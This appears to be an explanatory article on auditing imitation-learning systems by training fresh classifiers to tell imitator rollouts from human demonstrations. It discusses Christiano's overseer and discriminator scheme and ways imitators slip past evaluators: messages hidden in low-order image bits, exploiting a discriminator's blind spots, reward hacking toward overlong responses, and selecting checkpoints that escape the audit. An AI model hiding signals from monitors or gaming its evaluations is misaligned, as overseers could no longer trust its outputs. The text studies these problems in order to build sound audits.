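# Testing whether an imitator is humanlike with a newly trained classifier

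## What the audit asks, and why anyone wants it

An imitator is a machine-learning system trained to act as human demonstrators did, for example when driving or answering questions. One way to check how closely a trained imitator matches the humans is to record both, then train a new classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) to tell the two sets of recordings apart. This procedure is an audit, and the new program is the audit classifier. If it does better than chance on recordings it wasn't trained on, the imitator differs from the humans in some way that is visible in the recordings. If it doesn't, it is much less obvious what to conclude.

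### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that produces such systems. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as acquiring a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by observing and imitating proficient agents. A demonstration is a recorded episode of the human's behaviour, and a rollout is a complete episode produced by running the imitator. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the imitator to predict what the human did next in each situation in the demonstrations. ALVINN, a driving system of the late 1980s, learned to map camera images to control commands this way. The first phase of training a language model consists of predicting the next piece of human-written text, which Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language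 Model Post-Training*, also class as cloning. Errors compound in cloning because the imitator's own actions, rather than the human's, determine the next situation in a rollout, so a small slip can lead somewhere that no demonstration covers, and more slips follow. If the imitator errs at a rate ε per step in situations the human reached, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow with T²ε instead of Tε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is ten mistakes instead of a tenth of one.

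Adversarial imitation addresses this problem by letting the imitator act during training and grading what it does. A second program, the training discriminator, learns to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrations, while the imitator learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator labels as human. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) describe the goal as behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's. They trained more than 500,000 agents on simulated robot tasks and found that both the quality of the imitation and the ranking of design choices depended on whether the demonstrations came from a human operator or another program. They conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. The result of auditing a copy of a program therefore may not hold for copies of people.

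### A hypothesis about two distributions

People do not do the same thing every time, so one human episode and one rollout can differ even when the imitation is perfect. The comparison has to be between distributions. Let P be the probability distribution of human episodes and Q the distribution of the imitator's episodes, with both starting from the same range of situations. The audit tests the null hypothesis

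P = Q,

which means that every possible episode is exactly as probable from the imitator as from the human. The auditor never sees P or Q, only a finite sample from each, and the test ends in one of two ways: it rejects the null hypothesis and reports a difference, or it does not.

Such a test can indicate a difference when there is none, or miss one that exists. The false-alarm rate is the probability of the first error. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given kind and size.

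*Against mimicry*, an Arbital post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a human training a robot to stack blocks. The human stacks them in about three seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The human never stacks them slowly. We can add three hypothetical robots to this example: one that nearly copies the human but is slow one time in twenty, one that can succeed only slowly, and one that always fails.

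| Behaviour | Human | Near-copy | Slow robot | Failing robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stack | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Collapse | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Slow stack | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Total variation distance from the human | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The last row measures how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

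TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all events A.

For a short list of behaviours, the distance is also half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities in each row. For the near-copy, that is half of (0.05 + 0 + 0.05), or 0.05. One event that attains the maximum is "slow stack", which has probability 0 for the human and 0.05 for the robot. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no behaviour in common.

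Suppose the auditor knows the human's column exactly, watches twenty rollouts, and reports a difference if three or more end in a collapse. An imitator identical to the human would trigger this rule about 7.5% of the time by chance, which is the false-alarm rate. The rule's power is 100% against the failing robot but only 7.5% against the near-copy, whose rollouts end in a collapse exactly as often as the human's. Another rule, "report a difference if any stack is slow", has no false alarms and catches the near-copy 64% of the time, but it never catches the failing robot.

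It makes little sense to call an audit powerful without saying which differences it can detect. In a real audit, the classifier learns its rule from data instead of receiving it from the auditor, but that rule will still detect some differences and miss others.

### Why a match would matter for safety

Total variation distance is defined over all events, including harmful ones. If P = Q, the imitator does each harmful thing exactly as often as the human does, even harms that nobody thought to list beforehand. Most safety tests need someone to specify what bad behaviour looks like, but this one uses the human's record as the standard. Christiano describes the ideal case as a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it would not plot to seize power unless its user would have.

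In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) list "robust human imitation" among eight research problems for the same reason. Writing out all human goals by hand looks hopeless to them, but they think a system might safely aim to do what a trusted human would have done with time to think. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an imitator that caused human extinction would be easy to tell from any human.

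The argument is sound for an exact match, but an exact match also copies the demonstrator's faults. If the demonstrator drops the blocks one time in twenty, so will the imitator, and if the demonstrator is careless or malicious, the imitator will be too. A more serious problem is that a near match guarantees much less than an exact one about rare harms. If the demonstrator does something harmful once in a million episodes, an imitator within a total variation distance of 0.001 could do it about once in a thousand.

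Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) address this worry in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They observe that a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should trouble us far more than a rise from 1% to 2%, and they prove a theorem aimed at the first kind of rise. Their imitator keeps learning while it acts. It maintains a set of candidate models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it hands the decision back to the human. Under the theorem, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the human in charge throughout stays unlikely with this imitator in charge, although the guarantee strengthens only slowly as the event gets rarer. In a toy simulation of a travel agent with three fussy clients, the imitator consulted the human about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client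 quit in any of twenty runs.

The proof holds only if the true description of the human is among the candidates, which the three admit is infeasible in many settings. Someone must also choose the imitator's level of caution well, with no general guidance on how, and the world must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. No such theorem covers a neural network that is trained on a fixed set of demonstrations and then deployed. Christiano likewise points out that a real copycat cannot meet its objective exactly, so its behavior depends on how it falls short. Without a proof, the remaining option is to check the finished system.

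The safety argument from matching applies far more directly to a base model, which only predicts, than to the finished product built on it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learners, which are trained to maximise a reward, with a penalty for straying from the base model.

### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

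In September 2015, Christiano gave an early and unusually explicit account of indistinguishability as a safety property, in a post now available on Arbital as *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. His scheme involves Hugh, a human overseer; Arthur, the AI system in training; and Eva, a second AI system. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, such as writing an explanatory document, and Eva classifies each output as Hugh's or Arthur's. Arthur's training rewards only outputs that Eva attributes to Hugh.

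So far this is adversarial imitation. Christiano adds that Hugh cooperates by trying to pass for Arthur, though he must always accomplish the task. Hugh's cooperation is needed because machines and humans have different abilities, and a machine may be unable to copy a person exactly in any rich domain. Christiano points out that if a block-stacking robot can succeed only slowly, then by several natural standards, including the probability that robot and human do the same thing, it imitates the human best by failing every time. Total variation distance instead scores the slow robot and the failing robot equally, at 0.95, which is still a problem because only the slow one stacks any blocks. If Hugh slows down to ten seconds, the tie disappears because Arthur can match his slow success. An audit of such a system would have to compare Arthur with the slowed-down Hugh, not with Hugh's ordinary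 behavior.

Christiano gives two arguments for safety. First, the game doesn't reward Arthur for effects on the outside world, so only Hugh chooses actions for their consequences. Second, Eva provides some further reassurance because Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she can treat it as a sign that Arthur produced it. This gives Arthur an incentive to avoid such actions, and the operators can also block any action that Eva attributes to Arthur.

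The argument depends on the condition "if Eva is able to recognise". Taylor and colleagues give a counterexample in which an evaluator that understands grammar but not content trains the imitator to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are right. They also describe messages hidden in the lowest-order bits of a picture, which even a more intelligent evaluator could not detect. Some differences that Eva can detect are harmless. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the machine cannot learn to. Eva can then correctly use the rule "If it collects a star, it's a human".

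Eva is mostly a training discriminator, since Arthur learns from her verdicts. But Christiano also sketches a version closer to an audit, for systems already in use. Most of the time Arthur's action goes ahead. Occasionally, either at random or because an error is suspected, the system pauses before acting. Hugh then studies the situation and proposes an action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses which is which. She scores 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur gets the opposite score.

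### What one result leaves open

If an audit classifier fails to distinguish an imitator from the human it imitates, calling the imitator humanlike conflates three questions with different answers.

The audit directly shows only whether one classifier found a difference between one pair of samples, with episodes recorded in one way. If the recordings of block-stacking leave out the time, a slow stack and a fast stack look the same, and no classifier, however strong, will separate the near-copy from the human.

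*How large can the difference be?* The auditor wants an upper limit on the total variation distance, and a failed detection does not supply one by itself. The "any slow stack" rule misses the near-copy in 36% of audits of twenty rollouts, even though the near-copy's distance from the human is still 0.05. To set a limit, the auditor needs the classifier's accuracy, the number of episodes, and evidence about what the classifier would have caught.

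More data from the audited situations cannot show whether the imitator will behave the same way elsewhere, because P and Q describe behaviour in those situations only. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, notes that low imitation error does not guarantee that a cloned robot will succeed once it is running. Success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) gives evidence of the same problem in models of human thinking. It compares language models with people on measures of how they work through a task. Off-the-shelf models were between 0.86 and 1.65 from the human pattern on a standardised scale, and models fine-tuned to match that pattern came within 0.22. The gains shrank on tasks whose measures did not overlap with those used in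 the fine-tuning, which an audit of only the original tasks would have missed.

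## Why the classifier must be new to the imitator

The discriminator trained during adversarial imitation can't replace a new classifier, even though it has compared the imitator with the demonstrations thousands of times. Its accuracy will be 0.5 if the imitator's behaviour matches the human's exactly, because no classifier can then do better than chance. But its accuracy can also be 0.5 when the imitator is still easy to tell from the human.

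### Why a training discriminator can score 0.5

A discriminator trained alongside the imitator may fail to tell it from humans because the discriminator has had too little training. Developers want a discriminator that gives the imitator useful feedback, which isn't always the strongest one they could build. In *Variational Approaches for Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks*, Rosca and colleagues (2017) updated some of their image generators twice for every update of the discriminator, because this stabilised training and gave much better images. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a discriminator that is updated only when the music system's recent output has scored well enough for realism.

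The imitator also changes while the discriminator is learning. Suppose the block-stacking robot stacks slowly in 30% of its rollouts and otherwise behaves like the human. The discriminator learns to label slow stacks as the robot's and everything else as the human's. It is right about every human episode and 30% of the rollouts, so its accuracy is 65%. The robot then learns to avoid slow stacks, but its pile now collapses 35% of the time instead of 5%. The discriminator's old rule now labels everything as human, so its accuracy falls to 50%. Yet the robot is no closer to the human, since the total variation distance is 0.30 in both cases. A new classifier trained on the current rollouts would learn to label collapses as the robot's and reach 65% again.

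Something similar happens with language models. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate the responses of a larger one, GPT-5 Chat. They point out that a fault that is rare in the imitator's latest responses can drop out of the discriminator's training even though the imitator can still produce it. In one run of 748 updates with the standard method, the discriminator's accuracy on new responses averaged 0.894 but fell below 0.5 six times, with a low of 0.414. Anyone who had used that discriminator to test the imitator during one of those dips would have concluded that it was indistinguishable from GPT-5 Chat.

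Even a well-trained, up-to-date discriminator has blind spots. Each training update moves the imitator towards behaviour that this particular discriminator labels as human. The imitator can get there by becoming more humanlike, but also by shifting its remaining differences from humans into features that the discriminator does not detect.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured the resulting gap in a related problem. They trained a network to turn tweets into lists of numbers useful for predicting sentiment. An adversary tried to predict the author's race from the same numbers, and the network learned to make it fail. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where chance was 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier on the finished network's output, using the same architecture and data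 as the adversary. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Using larger adversaries or several at once reduced the information about race that remained in the numbers, but nothing they tried removed it completely.

### Independent critics for image generators

Researchers on generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn by competing with a discriminator, had already begun to train separate classifiers for evaluation. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, 2017) used a critic, a kind of discriminator that gives each image a score instead of a label. The difference between the average scores of real and generated images approximates the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

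For evaluation, Danihelka and colleagues trained an additional, independent critic to separate generated images from a validation set of real images that the generator had not trained on. The generator received no gradients (signals for how to change its parameters) from this critic. They kept the critic's architecture the same throughout so that they could compare scores across generators.

The independent critic correctly ranked generators of different depths that had been trained by maximum likelihood, which needs no discriminator. It also exposed overfitting, since its scores put the generated images much closer to the training images than to the test images. This gap would not appear if the generators had learned only what the two sets share. Rosca and colleagues adopted the independent critic because it also catches generators that produce only a few kinds of image. They started training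 the critic halfway through the generator's training so that the critic would not overfit the validation images.

Even an independent critic can miss flaws, however. Danihelka and colleagues chose generators that let them calculate the exact probability density of any image. The generators trained against a critic produced more coherent faces, but they gave real faces a lower density than a uniform distribution would. They had concentrated their probability on a very small fraction of the possible images, in which the pixels were too strongly correlated. Danihelka and colleagues suggest that detecting this may take a more powerful critic.

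In *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019) compared three discriminators for each generator. They split the real training images in half and trained the generator on only one half.

| | Original | Auxiliary | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it trains | Alongside the generator | Alongside the generator | After the generator is finished |
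| Real images it trains on | The half the generator learns from | The same half | Either half |
| Generator learns from it | Yes | No | No |
| Score tracks the generator's quality | No | Yes | Yes |

On two of the three image collections, the original discriminator's score on test images stayed around zero, as a random discriminator's would. The auxiliary and independent discriminators measured a clear difference between real and generated images, which generally shrank as the generators improved. When the original discriminator was small, the generator could reduce its loss to zero without reducing the difference that the auxiliary discriminator measured.

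Adlam and colleagues describe this mainly as underfitting by the original discriminator, but also suggest that it could be a kind of overfitting by the generator. The experiment's design favours the second explanation. The auxiliary discriminator had the same architecture as the original and was trained on the same images and the output of the same changing generator. It differed only in its random starting weights and in sending no feedback to the generator, and those two changes were enough to make its score informative. Training independent discriminators after the generator was finished added less. Compared with the auxiliary discriminator, they found broadly similar differences on one image collection and often larger ones on another.

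### What independence requires

An audit classifier should start from new random weights, or at least from weights unrelated to the imitator's. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead built their discriminator from a copy of the imitator's parameters with an extra output added. This is a convenient way to get a capable text classifier, but an audit classifier built this way may inherit the imitator's insensitivity to some differences.

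The audit should use demonstrations the imitator has never trained on. An imitator that had memorised its training demonstrations and replayed them at random would match them perfectly, so an audit that reused them would find no difference. Adlam and colleagues saw no such memorisation in their generators, but Danihelka's group did, so an auditor cannot assume it is absent.

New demonstrations also guard against findings that hold in only one batch of data. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019) repeated Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on age and gender, but not the one on race. The new classifier's accuracy was between 53% and 54% on held-out tweets from the same collection but mostly fell to about 50% on text from other collections, so it had probably learned correlations specific to one sample. An audit can go wrong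 in the same way if its human episodes come from a few unusual people, which is one reason to split the data by person.

An audit classifier is less likely to share the discriminator's blind spots if it has a different architecture or takes a different form of input. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) warns against using semantic embeddings as input to a classifier that separates real human dialogue from simulated dialogue. These numerical summaries of a text's meaning keep what a person said but lose much of how they said it. The paper favors using a language model's full internal state instead. If developers follow this advice when they train the imitator, an auditor has good reason to include a classifier that reads something else, such as the raw text.

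### How reuse turns an audit into training

The last requirement is that no information from the audit reaches the imitator. An experiment by Chi and colleagues shows how quickly a classifier loses its value once the imitator is trained against it. They trained a language model on a larger model's responses, then froze it and trained a discriminator on its output, much as an auditor would. Finally, they froze the discriminator and used its score as the reward for training the language model further. After about 300 steps, the model was producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens (pieces of text), far longer than the larger model's. A discriminator that kept learning alongside the imitator prevented this for thousands of steps, but it was still a training discriminator, with all the weaknesses described above.

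Selection has the same effect, but more slowly. Suppose a developer saves twenty checkpoints, copies of the imitator from different points in its training, and audits each on 1,000 held-out episodes, half of them human. Suppose also that the classifier's true accuracy is 55% against every checkpoint. An audit with a 5% false-alarm rate finds a difference if the classifier labels at least 527 episodes correctly, so it will detect any given checkpoint about 93% of the time. But if the audits use separate episodes, the chance that at least one of the twenty goes undetected is about 75%. A developer who releases the checkpoint the classifier scored lowest on can usually say that its audit found no difference, although that checkpoint is no more humanlike than the other nineteen.

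In this example, the checkpoint escapes detection purely by luck, and a second audit on new episodes would probably catch it. New episodes help less when the checkpoints really differ in how well they exploit the classifier's blind spots. The developer has then selected for exploiting those blind spots, and detecting this requires a different classifier.

The same concern applies to choosing among training settings. Rosca and colleagues used their independent critic to compare sets of runs with different settings, and reported the quartiles of each set along with the best scores. That is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but the best run's score would overstate the quality of the generator that produced it. A developer who reads the audit, fixes the one fault it found and runs the same classifier again has also trained against it, even though the signal wasn't automatic.

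Developers still need to measure progress, so they can use one classifier freely during development and reserve other demonstrations, and another classifier, for a single audit at the end. If the imitator fails and is trained further, it needs a new classifier afterwards, because a classifier trained on one simulator can fail to detect another, and a retrained imitator may differ from its predecessor as much as two simulators differ from each other.

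### One strategy or every strategy

Christiano's scheme with Hugh, Arthur and Eva shows why training needs a stronger kind of evaluator than an audit does. In an Arbital post, he compares it with apprenticeship learning, a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. In each round of their method, Eva looks for a classifier that separates Hugh, the human, from every strategy Arthur has found so far. Arthur then looks for a new strategy that this classifier labels as Hugh's.

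Christiano emphasises the words "every strategy". If Eva trained only on Arthur's current strategy, the two could cycle indefinitely, with Eva losing each time. The block-stacking robot could alternate between slow stacks and collapses, and the discriminator would always have learned to detect the fault the robot had just given up. Eva needs a classifier that Arthur cannot learn to fool. One approach is to train her against all of Arthur's past strategies with equal weight, while rewarding her for being unpredictable.

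Current methods approximate this with a limited memory. Ma and colleagues fill half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier versions of the imitator, and below-chance readings in the run described above fell from six to one. But their store covers only about the last sixteen steps. *TAD* (2026), a method for training one robot controller to copy another, keeps the latest four batches.

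Kang and colleagues propose updating a human-versus-simulated classifier after every change to the generator. They want it to compare whole distributions of responses, because judges who compare responses in pairs don't notice a lack of variety. They discuss a language model that judges took for the human 70% of the time. A result so far from 50% means that the judges could tell the two apart quite well but applied the wrong label, even though Christiano's Eva would have lost that game. A model that always gives the most typically human answer can win such comparisons even if its answers vary much less than people's.

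An audit classifier has an easier task than Eva because the imitator has finished training and cannot adapt to the classifier. The classifier needs to recognise only one strategy, so its result applies only to that version of the imitator. A classifier that no strategy could fool would also work on future versions.

### Using several audit classifiers

Combining several classifiers helps when they are sensitive to different things. *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* reports that combining repeated runs of one classifier on the same features brought very modest gains, because the runs made highly correlated errors. The largest gains came from combining classifiers that used qualitatively different features. For a driving imitator, combining a classifier of steering with a classifier of routes would make more sense than training the steering classifier five times.

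Particle physicists searching for unknown particles face a similar problem, because they also compare two samples without knowing how they will differ. In *Multiple testing for signal-agnostic searches of new physics with machine learning*, Grosso and Letizia (2024) varied a classifier's width, a setting that controls how fine a difference it can detect. In simulated collisions, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, a narrow setting detected a sharp signal 9.6% of the time and a diffuse signal 1.7% of the time. A wide setting detected the sharp signal 2.3% of the time and the diffuse signal 22% of the time. A test that combined six settings detected them 6.5% and 23% of the time, which is close to the better single setting for the sharp signal and equal to it, within the margin of error, for the diffuse signal.

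Running more tests also produces more false alarms. Five independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate will produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed rate by the number of tests, so that each of the five has to meet a 1% standard. Audit classifiers that examine the same episodes are not independent, however. *A Neural Network-Based Approach to Normality Testing for Dependent Data* (2023) points out that Bonferroni is then stricter than necessary, and that Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values, is no longer valid. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no difference.)

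A better remedy is to measure how the whole set of classifiers behaves when human and imitator outputs don't differ. The auditor records the smallest p-value that any classifier gives, then shuffles the "human" and "imitator" labels at random, reruns every classifier, and records the smallest p-value again. The auditor repeats the shuffling several hundred times, and reports a difference if at most 5% of the shuffles give a smallest p-value at or below the original. Grosso and Letizia calibrated the smallest p-value in a similar way, using simulated data instead of shuffled labels, and found it the most robust of the four ways they tried of combining p-values. The product of the p-values did better when several classifiers each gave some evidence of a difference, and the average did well when all the classifiers performed about equally.

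Each added classifier raises the standard of evidence for the rest, so weak or redundant ones can reduce the audit's power. The auditor should choose a short, varied list before seeing any results, as *A general nonparametric framework for testing hypotheses about function-valued parameters* (2026) recommends for a related family of tests. The audit report should include the results from every classifier on the list. If five independent classifiers each have a 70% chance of detecting a real difference, there is an 83% chance that at least one will miss it, and a developer could truthfully publish only that result.

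## Assembling the human and imitator samples

An audit classifier learns whatever separates the human recordings from the imitator's, even if that has nothing to do with how humanlike the imitator is. The auditor's choices of what to record and how to divide the recordings therefore determine much of what the result means.

### What counts as one example

The classifier can sort single moments, short windows or whole episodes. Suppose a driver turns left at half of junctions and right at the rest, and always signals in the direction of the turn. An imitator also signals left half the time and turns left half the time, but makes the two choices independently.

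| Episode | Human | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Signal left, turn left | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Signal left, turn right | 0 | 0.25 |
| Signal right, turn left | 0 | 0.25 |
| Signal right, turn right | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A classifier that sees one action at a time cannot exceed 50% accuracy, because each action is as common in the imitator as in the human. A classifier that sees both actions can label every mismatched episode as the imitator's. It is right about all the human episodes and half of the imitator's rollouts, so its accuracy is 75%.

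Whole episodes contain every difference that shorter units contain, but there are fewer episodes to train on. Two hours of driving, filmed at 30 frames per second, provide 216,000 frames, 3,600 two-second windows and perhaps ten journeys. Ten journeys are too few to train most classifiers. The frames are far from independent, and an auditor who treats them as independent will get a p-value that is much too small. Windows are a compromise, but they hide any behaviour that lasts longer than the window, such as driving round the same block twice.

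Longer units don't always help. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, trained classifiers to tell human players from reinforcement learners navigating a 3D video game. One classifier read the character's position at single moments and took a majority vote over the recording, while another read the positions as a sequence. Both were 85% accurate on new recordings. Classifiers that used images had accuracies as low as 58%, and the researchers suspect that the video-based ones overfitted because there were only 100 human recordings. But these agents had learned to reach a goal, not to imitate people, so they probably differed from people in ways that were easy to see. A good imitator may differ only in ways of the signal-and-turn kind. An auditor with enough data can use two units and count them as two classifiers when correcting for multiple tests.

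### Matching situations and recordings

The simplest way to give both samples the same situations is to start each rollout where a human episode started. Devlin's group started the agents in the same area as the players and chose agent recordings with the same goals as the human recordings. They also masked a computer name tag and cut the last one to three seconds from the human videos. The players had to stop the recording by hand, so they appeared to stand still at the end, and a classifier could have scored well by detecting that pause.

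Such artefacts are easy to overlook. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examines GenImage, a large collection of real and AI-generated images for training detectors. The real images are JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression, and the generated ones are PNG files, which do not. One detector correctly labelled about 80% of uncompressed photographs of real faces as real, about 95% of the same photographs after slight compression, and all of them after heavy compression. The detector had partly learned to recognise compression. Image size was another shortcut, because each generator produces images of a fixed size. After the researchers removed both differences, two types of detector became over 11 percentage points more accurate on images from generators they had not trained on. In an audit, an artefact can therefore make a perfect imitator look different, and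 it can also keep the classifier from learning real differences in behaviour.

The auditor should remove differences that come from the recording setup and keep those that come from the imitator. A difference in episode length can come from either. Cutting every recording of the block-stacking robot to three seconds would hide the difference between a fast stack and a slow one. But if the software ends every rollout after 50 seconds and nobody stops the humans, a classifier can identify humans by episodes longer than 50 seconds. Giving the humans the same limit fixes this.

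Many episodes also involve someone else, such as a pedestrian or a customer. If that party is a person in the demonstrations and a program in the rollouts, the classifier may recognise the program. Hiding the other party from the classifier helps, which is why some audits of simulated users use only the user's turns. However, the imitator's actions still depend on what the other party did. Another option is to replay the other party's recorded behaviour in the rollout. This matches the two samples exactly at the start, but a recording can't react. A pedestrian who stepped back for the human driver will step back at the same moment in the rollout, wherever the imitator's car is.

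### Correcting for situations that differ

Sometimes the auditor cannot choose the situations, for example when the demonstrations come from years of ordinary driving and the rollouts from a test fleet. The question then is whether the imitator behaves as the human would in the same situation. If X is the situation and Y the behaviour, the null hypothesis changes from P = Q to

P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X) in every situation that occurs.

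A test of this hypothesis is a conditional two-sample test. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, describe a version that uses a classifier. It weights each rollout by the density ratio

r(x) = (density of situation x among the demonstrations) / (density of x among the rollouts),

so that a rollout counts for less if its situation is more common among the rollouts than among the demonstrations.

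Suppose the imitator behaves exactly like the human both by day and at night, but 80% of the demonstrations and only 50% of the rollouts take place in daylight. A classifier that labels every night-time episode as the imitator's is right about 80% of the demonstrations and 50% of the rollouts, so its accuracy is 65%. To match the demonstrations' mix of day and night, daytime rollouts get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and night-time ones get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Night-time rollouts then contribute 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the accuracy falls to (0.8 + 0.2)/2, or 50%. If the imitator braked too often at night, that difference would remain after weighting.

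In a real audit, the auditor has to estimate the ratio. Lee and colleagues train the classifier on half of the data, with the same weights, and divide the other half between estimating the ratio and measuring the weighted accuracy. In their experiments, they used 80% of that half to estimate the ratio, which left only 10% of all the data for measuring the accuracy.

The method works only when both samples cover the same situations. If the test fleet never drove in snow, weighting its rollouts can't reveal how the imitator drives in snow. Rare situations also cause trouble, because a few rollouts can receive enormous weights. In one simulation, each situation consisted of ten numbers and the two groups behaved differently. With samples of 2,000 and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the classifier test detected the difference 99% of the time when the density ratio had an upper limit, but only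 8.8% when it had none. Even with the limit, the test gave false alarms 21.6% of the time when the samples had 200 items and the groups didn't differ. It also gave too many false alarms on a dataset with 81 features per situation when the researchers estimated the ratio with a simple linear model. A driving imitator's situation is a whole street scene, which is far harder to summarise.

Lee and colleagues also prove that when situations vary continuously, the auditor must assume something more about the distributions. Otherwise, any test that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% has at most 5% power against any difference, because no two episodes share exactly the same situation and an apparent difference in behaviour could always come from tiny differences in the situations. One solution is to assume that behaviour changes smoothly with the situation. Starting rollouts from the human's own situations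 avoids the problem, and is worth considerable effort.

The auditor should match or weight the samples only on conditions that the imitator did not cause. An imitator that drifts towards the kerb puts itself into situations that human drivers rarely face. Giving those situations less weight would hide the compounding errors that make imitation hard.

### Keeping each person on one side of the split

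Suppose an auditor has 50 episodes from each of twenty drivers and divides the 1,000 episodes at random between training and testing. Each driver has a favourite cruising speed. The imitator is perfect in that each rollout has the speed of a new driver from the same population. The classifier can learn the twenty speeds and label them as human and all others as the imitator's. It will score close to 100% on the test episodes, because the human ones come from the same twenty drivers. If the test drivers are new, the same rule labels almost everything as the imitator's, and accuracy falls to about 50%, as it should for a perfect imitator.

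*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives the example of two healthy people, who walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease, who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person is recorded ten times. If recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier can diagnose everyone correctly by recognising them. Its accuracy falls to about 50% when all of a person's recordings are kept in the same set. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026) found the same problem in real brain recordings from 63 people, 33 of whom had depression. Splitting the recordings into two-second segments and ignoring who they came from made a classifier seem better at detecting depression than it was.

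Shuffling the labels directly tests whether a classifier is recognising individual people. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* shuffled the diagnoses child by child, so that all of one child's recordings still had the same label. The shuffled labels contain no information about autism, so an average accuracy above 50% has to come from recognising the children. An auditor can run the same test on the demonstrations alone by labelling a random half of the people "imitator".

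Splitting by person doesn't remove every confound. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* gives the example of a study whose healthy participants are all younger than the patients, so a classifier could detect age instead of illness. Similarly, an imitator of young drivers will differ from older drivers however the auditor splits the data. The same paper suggests trying both a random split and a split by person. In an audit, much higher accuracy with the random split would suggest that the classifier recognises individuals.

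A demonstration and a rollout matched by starting situation should also stay on the same side of the training/test split, along with the demonstrator's other episodes. Suppose both start at the same unusual junction, but the demonstration goes into the training set and the rollout into the test set. The classifier may learn that this junction means "human" and misclassify the rollout. If this happens often, accuracy falls below 50%, and a real difference may go unnoticed. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) traces below-chance results in a brain-imaging analysis to a similar cause, a trial order that was balanced across the whole experiment but not within each training and test set.

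### Comparing humans with humans

A real-versus-real control is the same audit run on two sets of human demonstrations. The classifier's accuracy should be close to 50%. If it is higher, the classifier can distinguish people, recording days or cameras, so the auditor cannot attribute a similar accuracy in the main audit to the imitator's behaviour. The two sets should contain different people and be as large as the sets in the main audit. Repeating the control with several splits of the demonstrations is also useful, because one split may happen to put all the cautious drivers in the same set.

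This control cannot reveal an artefact that affects only the rollouts, since both sets are human. Comparing two halves of GenImage's real photographs, for example, would have missed the difference in file format between the real and generated images. To catch such artefacts, the auditor can pass human behaviour through the imitator's recording process, for example by replaying a driver's steering commands in the simulator, and then audit the result against the original recordings.

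### Two audits of simulated fruit flies

Fruit flies make good subjects for such controls because researchers can film many genetically similar animals in the same arena. *Evaluation metrics for behaviour modeling* (Im, Kwak and Branson, 2020) used 15-minute videos of ten male and ten female flies from three genetic lines: a control line, one whose males court persistently and one whose members avoid each other. The researchers trained four models to predict a fly's next movement from its past movements and an estimate of what it could see and touch. To test a model, they put one simulated fly among 19 recorded ones and trained a classifier on trajectories of 60 frames, or two seconds. They split the data by video, so no fly appeared in both training and testing.

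| Compared with real courting males | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Courting males from other videos | 51.1% |
| Simulated, convolutional network | 62.2% |
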